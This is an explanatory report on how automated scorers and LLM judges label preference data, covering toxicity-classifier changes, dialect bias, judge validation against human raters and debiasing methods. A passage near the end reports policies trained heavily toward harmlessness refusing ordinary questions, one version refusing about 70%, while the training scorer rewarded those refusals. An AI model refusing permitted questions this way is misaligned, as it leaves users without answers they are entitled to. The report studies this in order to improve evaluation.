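| Scorer's training data and raters | 90,000 forum comments, 400 American raters, 12 of them AAE speakers | Did the raters misread some kinds of text? |
| Prompt or rubric | "Mark any rude or profane comment as toxic" | Did every swear word count as toxic? |
| Text scored | First 500 characters of the reply, without the user's question | Did the scorer have the context and the whole reply? |
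| Date | March 3, 2026 | Which other labels might have the same problem? |
| Rescaling | Mean 0.10, standard deviation 0.30 | What was the original score? |
| Threshold | Toxic at 0.50 or above | Would another cutoff change the label? |
| Later edits | Pair rebuilt on April 9 without the humor score | Did a change in the weights pick the winner? |

Here the score resulted from the rubric, because the raters had followed its instruction to mark profanity. Without that entry, the developer might blame the raters and hire new ones, who would follow the same instruction and mark the reply as toxic again.

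If the rescaling entry is missing, a developer who has only the rescaled score cannot tell whether the original toxicity score was high or low. The reply's rescaled score is 2.0, but an original score of 0.14 would also become 2.0 in a dataset with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.02.

Software can save some of these entries automatically. Distilabel, a labeling tool from Argilla, can store an LLM judge's name, rating and reasons with each response. Other details are easy to lose. In the forum thread *Where can I find wildchat-50m judgement data documentation?*, a user asked how the creators of a dataset of judge scores had handled non-numeric grades. The reply was that there seemed to be no documentation apart from the paper and the code.

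### Perspective's changing scores

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered its toxicity-scoring service Perspective for free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 29 of them, researchers used Perspective's scores to filter training text, and in 61 they used the scores to evaluate language models.

Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a version number to cite or a list of changes. It announced updates in an online group, but said it could not announce every update there. Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain, since slurs and coded language change, but the updates made old and new scores hard to compare.

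Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by rescoring old data, including RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings used to test whether a model continues them in a toxic way. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in the toxicity part of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

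The newer scores may well have been more accurate. But if a developer scored one reply before such an update and its competitor afterward, the second reply could win just because the newer model gave lower scores. The developer could find the problem by checking version numbers. Without them, the result would look like a preference for whatever kind of reply the developer scored later.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. That many characters is roughly 85 words of English, so a 100-word reply could end with an insult that had no effect on its score.

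Missing information about the raters makes bias harder to explain. Researchers outside Jigsaw can measure how often Perspective wrongly flags AAE but, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, they cannot tell whether the cause was the choice of raters, their instructions or the texts they rated. Dixon and colleagues had the training comments, so they could trace errors on the word "gay" to an imbalance in those comments.

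Perspective was more open than most commercial services, because Jigsaw published model cards, training data and its own bias tests. Hartmann and colleagues warn that closed competitors may be no better.

### One tool as both target and yardstick

Researchers have used Perspective to label training data and then to test the resulting models, so a model that has learned Perspective's bias against a dialect gets a better score for avoiding that dialect. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this repeated use hides and amplifies errors. Human raters can catch such errors, as they did for Welbl and colleagues, but a developer who doesn't know that the training labels came from Perspective has no reason to look for a different test.

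Jigsaw said in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that Perspective would stop working after December 31, 2026, and that demand for this kind of standalone tool had fallen. It is not offering direct help with switching to another service. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement or check an old label by rescoring the text with Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers save their scores before then, along with the query date, the threshold and, if available, the version. They have released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can compare future classifiers against this archive, but cannot use it to recover scores from earlier versions of Perspective or to score new replies.

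For the longer term, they want researchers to build and govern their own measurement tools. Their ten requirements include:

- a permanent version number for every model
- a clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops being valid
- scores that reflect how much people disagree
- public training data and annotation instructions
- independence from the systems the tool evaluates
- funding from several institutions, so that one withdrawal cannot end the service

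They also ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions and annotation guidelines. They make the proposal in a position paper and have not tested a replacement or estimated its cost.

### How reuse passes errors on

Switching classifiers does not necessarily produce independent labels. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Hartmann and colleagues note that it therefore inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

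Preference datasets can pass on simpler mistakes. Argilla found one in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had given each response an overall score and a critique. When Argilla's staff sorted the responses by score, some of the highest-scoring ones were bad. GPT-4 had criticized these responses harshly, but their recorded scores were usually 10 out of 10. Argilla had narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples when it announced its findings. A program that misread a 1 as a 10 could produce this pattern, although the announcement did not identify a cause.

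About 2,000 examples would affect at most 3% of UltraFeedback's 63,967 instructions. But a bad response with a score of 10 will nearly always become the chosen response or tie for first. The saved critiques made the fault easy to confirm. If UltraFeedback had contained only scores, someone would have had to judge the responses again.

By then, Zephyr's developers had already trained their chatbot on response pairs based on the scores. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the company reported the fault to both UltraFeedback's maintainers and Zephyr's developers. Argilla then trained its own model, Notus, from the same starting point as Zephyr, but chose responses by the average of GPT-4's four aspect ratings instead of the overall score.

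This changed the chosen response in about half of the pairs. Most of the changes came from replacing one scoring method with another, so the figure is not an error rate. Notus did slightly better than Zephyr on one chatbot benchmark (91.4% against 90.6%) and slightly worse on another (7.30 against 7.34). The comparison cannot show how much harm the faulty scores did, because many other labels changed too.

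Argilla later learned that UltraFeedback also contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark it had used to test both models. It warned that the models' TruthfulQA results were probably inaccurate. A record of where UltraFeedback's prompts came from would have let Argilla remove the TruthfulQA prompts before training.

Even a careful conversion of scores into pairs loses information. *Helpful or Safe?* examines a version of UltraFeedback that combines the four aspect scores into a single choice. When the more helpful response is less safe, that choice has to favor either helpfulness or safety, and the resulting label does not record the conflict.

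Sometimes a response is labeled "chosen" without being judged. Argilla describes cleaning a popular preference dataset whose creators had assumed that the response from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was always the best.

### Checking public pairs with a reward model

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, audited five public DPO datasets. They scored both responses in each pair with a reward model and checked whether the chosen response scored higher. In four of the datasets (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. It scored higher more often in the fifth dataset, which contains only programming tasks, perhaps because errors in code are easier to identify.

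The labels on the other 20% to 30% of pairs are doubtful but not necessarily wrong, because reward models make many mistakes too. The two in Zhou and colleagues' tests chose the better response about 83% of the time. The following invented example has 1,000 pairs, 100 of them mislabeled, and a reward model that is right about 80% of the mislabeled pairs and 80% of the rest.

| | Reward model agrees with the label | Reward model disagrees |
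|---|---|---|
| 900 correct labels | 720 | 180 |
| 100 wrong labels | 20 | 80 |

The reward model agrees with 74% of the labels, which is within the range that Djuhera and colleagues found. Yet 180 of the 260 doubtful labels are correct, and the check misses 20 wrong ones. It would miss more if the reward model and the original labeler shared a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

This is a real possibility because the reward model in the audit was trained on a mixture of preference datasets. Djuhera and colleagues repeated a brief version of the check with a second reward model and got similar results. That makes a quirk of one model a less likely explanation, but reward models often share biases.

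Disagreement with a reward model can still help select data. Djuhera and colleagues combined it with ratings of prompt quality and task type to build UltraMix, which has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO. Training on UltraMix instead of TuluDPO raised one Llama model's average benchmark score from 54.0 to 56.0. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, and some of that gain may come from TruthfulQA prompts in the part of UltraMix drawn from UltraFeedback.

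The benchmarks mostly tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they do not show whether the filter made the labels fairer. If reward models penalize a dialect, removing the pairs on which they disagree with people could remove the labels that contradict the bias. A developer who filters this way should record which reward model they used.

### When the judge and the policy share ancestors

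If two judges each mislabel 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same pair only 4% of the time. Two identical copies of one judge will both be wrong 20% of the time, so the second copy's agreement adds no evidence. For models that learned from one another, the rate is between 4% and 20%.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favors models that learned from models related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then trained separate copies of a small model, called students, on each set of answers. The three original models judged the students against one another on two benchmarks.

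For each student, the preference leakage score compares the related judge's verdict with the average of two judges:

leakage = (win rate from the related judge − average win rate) / average win rate

The researchers average this over the two students in a comparison. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%, the score is 20%.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama, so a judge does not always favor its own student. A larger Qwen student produced the same pattern. The score measures disagreement between judges, and the main experiment included no human ratings, so we cannot tell from the score which judge was biased.

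Li and colleagues then trained Mistral models on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, and varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the answers.

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using different prompts | 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
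| A model from a different series in the same family wrote them | 2.8% |

The effect was almost as strong when the judge's student wrote the answers for a new student. A record that names only the model that wrote the answers would therefore not show the connection to the judge. Developers may also be unable to discover that connection, since most companies do not disclose their training data.

The leakage score was much lower, at 5.2%, when students learned from the judges' preferences through DPO instead of imitating their answers. The DPO setup is closer to how developers use judge-labeled preference pairs. If the students were evenly matched, a score of 5.2% would mean that each student won about 53% of comparisons under its related judge and 47% under the other.

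The judge for LLM-jp-4 influenced the policy by both routes, so high scores from that judge would be weak evidence that the policy had improved.

The judges could not reliably recognize their students' answers, with accuracy ranging from 30% to 53%. But a small classifier trained for the task identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Some of the clues were in the style. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 as the judge in that test because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

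### What documentation standards ask for

Two voluntary formats cover much of the information in a provenance record. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Gebru and colleagues, includes questions about how the creators obtained the data, whether they inferred any of it with a model, and whether they checked the result. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, have sections for a model's version, training data and decision thresholds.

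Because the formats are voluntary, developers can leave out the details that matter most. The card for humor-no-humor has a section on training data but no description of the jokes. Perspective also had model cards, but its raters remained undocumented.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This summary is far less detailed than a record of the scorer, rubric and threshold behind each label.

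For LLM judges of toxicity, Hartmann and colleagues recommend disclosing the system prompt and settings and using a model with a fixed version. OpenAI's moderation service does not meet the last recommendation because developers request "omni-moderation-latest", a name that can refer to a different model after an update. For moderation models such as ShieldGemma, developers also need to record the written policy.

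Developers could track changes to a judge's rubric the way EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a tool for evaluating language models, tracks changes to its tests. Every test has a version number. Contributors raise it whenever a change would make results no longer comparable with earlier ones, and they record the date and the reason.

Information about raters is harder to publish safely. Details about their backgrounds could help explain a bias against a dialect, but could also reveal who they are, especially in a small community. Hartmann and colleagues faced a similar problem with their archive of scores, and released record numbers instead of the original texts.

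## Checking machine labels against human raters

A provenance record shows how a scorer produced a label, but not whether people would agree with it. A developer can check agreement before training by having people rate a sample of the same responses and comparing their ratings with the machine labels.

### Choosing responses and raters

The sample that human raters check should come from the responses that the scorer will label. A high score on a classifier's own test data, like humor-no-humor's, is weak evidence that it is accurate on laundry advice. If a program turns the scores into preference pairs, the developer should also sample those pairs, because selecting pairs by score gap can concentrate the scorer's errors.

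Raters need the scorer's definition of the attribute and the full conversation, but they should not see the scorer's label or know which model wrote the response. Several people should rate each response, because with only one rating the developer cannot tell whether the scorer made a mistake or people disagree about the response. Raters who do not know a dialect may make the same mistakes as a toxicity classifier, so some raters of responses in that dialect should speak it.

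### Raw agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of responses that the classifier and the human raters label the same way. In an invented example, a developer checks a toxicity classifier on 1,000 responses, 100 of them in a dialect. The human label is the majority vote of several raters.

| | Dialect | Standard English | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels toxic | 9 | 85 | 94 |
| Both labels harmless | 49 | 707 | 756 |
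| Only the classifier's label toxic | 36 | 58 | 94 |
| Only the human label toxic | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Raw agreement | 58% | 88% | 85% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The overall figure is an average of two very different ones:

0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 58% = 85%

The raters found only 15% of the replies toxic, so a program that marked every reply as harmless would also reach 85% agreement with them. A developer who saw only the 85% would probably accept the classifier.

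Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this kind of easy agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

With two possible labels and a large sample, the expected disagreement is about 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of all labels, human and machine, that are "toxic". For the dialect replies, 45 of the classifier's 100 labels and 15 of the 100 human labels are toxic, so q is 0.30 and the expected disagreement is 42%. The observed disagreement is also 42%, so alpha is zero, which means the classifier and the human raters agree no more often than labels paired at random from the combined pool.

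Alpha does not show the direction of the errors, so the developer has to count the errors in each direction separately. In standard English, the classifier wrongly labels 58 replies toxic and 50 harmless. In the dialect, it wrongly labels six replies toxic for every one it wrongly labels harmless. It flags 42% of the harmless dialect replies as toxic, compared with 8% of the harmless standard English ones. When the labels are numerical scores, the developer can instead subtract the human rating from the scorer's rating for each reply and average the differences within each group, keeping the plus or minus signs.

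Measuring a judge's consistency across dialects cannot replace comparing its labels with human ratings. Faisal and colleagues defined dialectal consistency as one minus the average absolute difference between a judge's accuracy on a standard language and its accuracy on the dialects, so a judge that was equally inaccurate on all of them would have perfect consistency. Their three LLM judges averaged 96% on this measure, but the toxicity levels they assigned matched those assigned by people only 49% of the time across all the language varieties.

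### How many responses to check

A sample of 1,000 sounds large, but it contains only 100 dialect replies. The 95% margin of error for their raw agreement is:

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) = 0.097, or about 10 percentage points

The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 68%. For the 900 standard English replies, the margin is only about 2 points.

Reducing the margin of error for dialect replies to 5 points would take about 375 of them, and a random sample would need 3,750 replies to include that many. Sampling each group separately takes fewer replies, for example 375 in dialect and 625 in standard English. The overall figure then has to weight each group by its share of the full dataset. A simple average over this sample would give 77% instead of 85%, because dialect replies make up a much larger share of the sample than of the dataset.

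These margins hold only if the replies are independent. If many replies answer the same prompt, or one person rates most of the dialect replies, the real uncertainty is larger.

### The human ceiling

Even an ideal scorer cannot match every rating when raters disagree, a limit often called the human ceiling. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also disagree with the majority vote, so an accuracy figure means little until the developer knows how well a person would do.

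Suppose three raters each choose the right label 80% of the time, independently of one another. Any two of them would agree on 68% of the responses. A scorer that is always right would match each rater 80% of the time and the majority vote 90% of the time. A scorer that matched individual raters 70% of the time would be slightly more accurate than a human rater, although 70% looks like a poor result.

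To compare a scorer with a person fairly, the developer should leave that person's vote out of the majority. In this example, each rater agrees 84% of the time with a majority that includes their own vote, which makes people look more reliable than they are.

Human raters' agreement with one another is a benchmark for judging a machine's agreement with them. In the check of GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 agreed with individual students more often than the students agreed with one another, although its agreement rate seemed low on its own.

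### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with individual raters into a decision about whether a model may replace them. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test goes through the raters one at a time:

1. Set one rater's labels aside.
2. On each item, compare how well the model and the absent rater match the remaining raters.
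3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the absent rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count toward both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε.

The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests.

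The allowance reflects the lower cost of machine labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 when the raters are crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. If the model does at least as well as a crowdworker on 78% of items, and the crowdworker does at least as well as the model on 84%, the model can still win because 0.78 is higher than 0.84 − 0.10. A model that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, but it may not be as good as a person.

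Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed the test with at least one type of prompt. For instance, GPT-4o-mini won against 12 of 13 people at rating prompt quality.

The exception was MT-Bench, the closest of the ten tasks to labeling preference pairs, in which experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations. On average, GPT-4o did at least as well as the absent expert on 77% of the comparisons, but it did not win against any of the three experts on the full dataset. This may be partly because each expert had judged only about 82 comparisons.

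Results also varied between attributes of the same text. One dataset contained experts' ratings of emotional support that LLMs gave queer teenagers. All the judge models passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on five other attributes, and none passed on the remaining four. In a dataset of summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. A developer who has validated a judge on one attribute, such as helpfulness, therefore still has to validate it on others, such as humor.

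### Results for newer judges

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to rate all the items, which rarely happens in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* removes this requirement. For each item, it draws three human ratings, replaces one of them with the model's rating, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. It repeats this on many resampled versions of the dataset to estimate the uncertainty. The largest acceptable loss depends on how much people disagree:

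allowed loss in alpha = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If the human alpha is 0.40, the model may lower it by up to 0.06.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). The number rose to 95 (47%) when a pass with any of up to five prompting methods counted, though this figure is somewhat generous because extra attempts give more chances to pass by luck.

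The table shows alpha for several subjective tasks with the default prompt, before and after one of the three human ratings was replaced.

| Task | Humans only | With Gemini 3.1 Pro | With GPT-5.6 Terra | With Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse in chatbot conversations | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot preferences (MultiPref) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
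| Irony | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The MultiPref results support replacing one of the three human raters with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the ratings agreed more closely when the model supplied one of them. Across all the datasets, agreement was higher than among people alone in 49 of the 71 passes. But no model passed on persuasiveness or on a dataset of hate speech ratings. The task mattered more than the choice of model or prompt, so a pass on one subjective attribute doesn't reliably predict a pass on another. None of the 20 datasets contains ratings of how funny a text is.

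One dataset of images has reliable correct answers, which let the researchers check the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for questions with right answers, but no such check is possible for humor or offensiveness.

Passing the test means little when the human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that gave random labels began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also note that no comparison with human labels can detect an error that the model shares with the raters. For example, if the raters and the model both mistake "his ass" for an insult, the model will appear to be an excellent replacement for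 the raters.

### Whose ratings to compare against

Pooling all the raters can hide a mismatch between machine labels and one group's ratings. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of chatbot conversations that lets researchers detect such a mismatch. Many people rated the safety of each conversation, and the dataset includes their demographics and the distribution of their votes instead of a single verdict.

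Omar and colleagues used the DICES-350 part of this collection to compare pooled results with results for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against the pooled raters with their best prompts: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Only Gemma also passed in each of the 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

A model can fail this test because it misjudges what a group considers safe, or because the group's ratings were too few or too varied to rule out an unacceptable loss. But Gemma passed among Latinx raters, so their ratings were sufficient for at least one model. A developer planning to use one of the other three models would have good reason to collect more ratings from this group first.

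Researchers disagree about what to do when groups or individuals rate the same item differently. Omar and colleagues argue that training and evaluation usually need one target for each item, so the judgment that raters share is the one that matters. A single label is also simple to use and averages out careless ratings. On this view, a model improves on a typical person if it agrees with the majority more often.

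The alternative annotator test also favors the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test always predicts the majority vote or, for numerical ratings, the average. A judge could therefore get a perfect result without ever giving a minority's answer. Omar and colleagues simulated pools with a larger and a smaller group of raters. Models that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while models that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

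Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that a single reward favors the majority view when people disagree, and that training then amplifies this effect. They accept that people may share a standard for some goals, such as safety, but not for questions on which cultures and beliefs differ. *DICES Dataset*, however, describes safety itself as "socially and culturally situated". If that is right, a majority vote is not enough even for toxicity labels.

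Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of their test for developers who want to preserve the spread of views. A model also fails this version if it makes the ratings agree much more than people do, because that agreement hides real variation.

With too few raters, both the majority vote and the vote split are unreliable. If 70% of people prefer reply A, a random panel of three will still favor reply B 22% of the time. Its vote split is an even rougher estimate of the split in the population.

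### Training on divided votes

Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models and giving each a weight, so that together they reproduce the split in human votes. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that favor one response equals the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average over pairs of:

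(weight of the reward models favoring A − share of people preferring A)²

Suppose 70% of people prefer the laundry reply with the joke. A single reward model's score gap can reflect how close the vote was, but the model always ranks the same reply first. If it ranks the reply with the joke first, its error for this pair is (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If three of four equally weighted reward models favor the joke, the error is (0.75 − 0.7)², or 0.0025.

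The researchers prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the acceptable error, not on the number of raters. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they approximate it by adding reward models one at a time, each trained on the remaining error. In their experiments, these sets matched the votes more closely than the best possible single reward could.

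Each reward model then trains its own policy. A chatbot could show answers from several policies, use the one that best fits a user's stated preference, or choose one at random according to the weights.

The method works even on the many datasets that do not record who cast each vote. But infinitely many combinations of individual preferences can produce the same vote splits, so a reward model in the set need not represent any real group of people. A developer therefore could not assume that one of the models reflects the views of AAE speakers.

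Calibration preserves raters' prejudices along with their legitimate differences. If 30% of raters mistake harmless African American English for abuse, a perfectly calibrated set gives 30% of its weight to reward models that reject it. Halpern and colleagues show that developers can remove extreme reward models with limited loss of calibration. But they identify those models by how often each model's choices differ from people's across all pairs. If dialect matters in only 1% of pairs, getting every one of them wrong raises a model's disagreement rate by at most one percentage point, so this method could easily miss the model.

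A developer who trains only one policy has to resolve each disagreement among raters. If the developer stores the individual votes, they can still see which group was overruled, and can retrain the policy if that decision turns out to be a mistake.

### Why the training scorer cannot validate itself

Papers on training for several attributes often report that the finished model scores higher on each one. When those scores come from the same scorers used in training, as in Yang and colleagues' evaluation, they cannot reveal the scorers' errors, and training can hide those errors. Suppose a toxicity scorer penalizes the word "damn". Training removes the word from replies about laundry, and their average toxicity score falls from 0.30 to 0.05. The replies are no less harmful than before, and the scorer's mistake is now hidden because the policy no longer writes the word that exposed it.

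Lee and colleagues re-scored their policies' responses with other reward models. When the policies gave most of the weight to harmlessness, they refused some harmless questions from HH-RLHF, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals as safer, but the new one penalized them.

This problem did not appear on BeaverTails, where the questions really were harmful and refusing was appropriate. A check on harmful questions alone would have missed it.

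In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), the evaluation scores came from models trained on the same preference dataset as the policies. The researchers compared two versions of their method, one using DPO and the other using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They also had GPT-4o estimate each policy's refusal rate on 817 ordinary questions from TruthfulQA. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

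| Training method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10% |
| PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 70% |

The PPO version scored higher on both attributes, including helpfulness, but refused about 70% of the ordinary questions. Liang and colleagues chose DPO for their main method.

They also compared that method with three others in a human evaluation. Volunteers ranked the responses to each question without knowing which model had written them. The new method's responses won 77.5% of comparisons for helpfulness, and the next best method's won 52.3%. For harmlessness, the new method's responses won 52.2%, behind two competitors at 58.6% and 55.0%. These results support the claim of greater helpfulness much better than the reward scores do.

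The volunteers mostly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings of the same responses, but they gave more weight to a direct answer and less to completeness than GPT-4o did. All the volunteers were computer science or engineering students with experience in machine learning or language research. Their rankings are independent of the training scorer, but other users might rank the same responses differently.

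## Correcting biased labels and the training that uses them

Suppose a check against human raters shows that a toxicity classifier flags harmless replies in dialect five times as often as harmless ones in standard English. The developer could collect better annotations, adjust the classifier, correct the training loss, limit what the reward can depend on, or filter the data. Most of these remedies move the labels toward a reference, such as one group's ratings or the score of a matching text, and pass on any errors in that reference.

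### Better annotation

The easiest change is to tell raters a text's likely dialect. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, this led raters to call fewer tweets in African American English offensive.

Training raters takes longer. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), two annotators labeled toxic language without written criteria, spending 4 and 4.5 hours in total. They rated their confidence at 2 and 3 out of 5, and one found much of the African American English (AAE) hard to understand. Two others had five hours of training and worked with written criteria. They spent 12 and 13 hours in total and rated their confidence at 4.5 and 4. This is weak evidence that training improves labels, because confidence is not accuracy and one of the trained annotators had studied AAE before.

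A developer can also recruit raters from the group that the texts are about. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had African American, LGBTQ and general pools of raters label the same 25,500 news comments, with five ratings per comment from each pool. The average ratings of the African American and general pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of the comments. The differences went in both directions, and the two pools did not differ significantly in how toxic they found the comments overall. Of the comments with a gap that large, the general pool called 7.2% toxic and the African American pool 4.5%.

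*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments as more offensive than other groups did. A developer who hires in-group raters should therefore not expect average toxicity scores to fall. In-group raters help by correcting the labels on particular texts, which the developer can look for first. In Goyal and colleagues' data, 71% of the comments with large rating differences mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no difference.

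The same approach works for other attributes. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used only in-group raters' judgments as the reference labels for emotion in tweets. These raters generally saw more emotion than outsiders did, but outsiders more often saw disgust in tweets with many features of African American English.

Suvarna and colleagues trained toxicity classifiers on in-group labels. Their Llama-based classifier outperformed OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5% on held-out posts with in-group labels, and by 9% on posts that included some surrounding conversation. A classifier can evidently learn in-group judgments, but fine-tuning on similar posts would probably have helped regardless of who labeled them, so the comparison with o4-mini does not isolate the effect of choosing in-group raters.

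For an existing dataset, relabeling may be enough. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) assumed that an AAE tweet and its standard English version deserve the same toxicity label. The paper used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets labeled toxic into standard English, and changed the label if a classifier rated the translation non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them on average.

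A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of non-toxic AAE tweets, down from 16.8%. Its F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test data had the same kind of labeling errors as the original training data, so part of that drop may not mean the classifier got worse.

The researchers warn against using this procedure in practice because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE, and the model could introduce toxic language while translating. They recommend using human translations and having AAE speakers or experts as annotators.

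### Making a scorer treat dialects alike

A developer can also train a scorer on dialect pairs. Kondapally and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using their paired tweets. They recorded the score the model gave each standard English tweet when rating it alone, then trained the model to give both versions that score. If the model had rated the standard version 4 for articulation and the AAE version 3, the target for both was 4. This method, called counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, needs no human ratings.

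When the model rated tweets alone, the training reduced the dialect gap for about half of the 12 traits. The gaps for laziness, unsophistication and incoherence shrank, while those for aggression and rudeness grew. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation as improved, but its results section lists them as worse.

In side-by-side comparisons, the gap shrank for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and grew for the other eight. The training targets came only from tweets rated alone, which may be why the improvement carried over poorly to comparisons. A developer who uses the judge to choose between two replies would need to test it on comparisons, and probably train it on them too.

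Kondapally and colleagues also tried an instruction to rate both dialects fairly. The instruction reduced bias in the side-by-side format and sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied with the wording and between runs.

A scorer that rates both dialects equally could still be wrong. If it rates a harmless joke in standard English as rude, this training teaches it to rate the AAE version as equally rude. Kondapally and colleagues used the standard English scores as targets because those scores were less negatively biased, not because they consider standard English the norm. They acknowledge that equal scores may be only a superficial fix.

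Activation steering changes a model's behavior without any training. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the researchers compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, for 7,000 AAE tweets and their standard English translations. They averaged the differences in activations between the two dialects and added a multiple of that average to the activations at four layers whenever the model ran.

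For all six models, steering increased by 4 to 14 percentage points the share of test pairs that got the same sentiment label. The share rose from 51% to 65% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 74% to 86% for Phi-4. Fine-tuning on text that continued in the same dialect raised the share by at most five points. Every model still gave different labels to at least 14% of pairs. Phi-3 also became noticeably worse at predicting standard English, with a 19% increase in perplexity. Steering requires access to a model's internals, which developers do not have when they use a commercial judge through an API.

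### Correcting the loss

Debiased DPO, which Xia and colleagues proposed in February 2026, leaves the scorer as it is and corrects for its errors during training. The developer needs a large set of N pairs with machine labels and a small set of n pairs with both machine and human labels. Write ℓ for the ordinary DPO loss on one pair, which is high when the policy's ranking contradicts the label. The corrected loss is:

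(1/N) Σ ℓ(machine label) − (1/n) Σ w · [ℓ(machine label) − ℓ(human label)]

The first sum runs over the large set and the second over the small one. The second term estimates how much the machine labels change the loss, and the method subtracts that amount.

Suppose each of 10,000 pairs contains a dialect reply and a standard English reply. People would choose the dialect reply 60% of the time, but the scorer chooses it only 45%. On 500 other pairs of the same kind, people choose the dialect reply 300 times and the scorer 225 times. Let a be the loss when a label favors the dialect reply and b the loss when it favors the standard one. For simplicity, a and b are the same for every pair and every w is 1.

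Loss on machine labels: 0.45a + 0.55b

Estimated bias: (0.45a + 0.55b) − (0.60a + 0.40b) = −0.15a + 0.15b

Corrected loss: 0.60a + 0.40b

This is the loss that human labels on all 10,000 pairs would have produced. Simply adding the 500 human labels to the machine labels would barely have changed the result.

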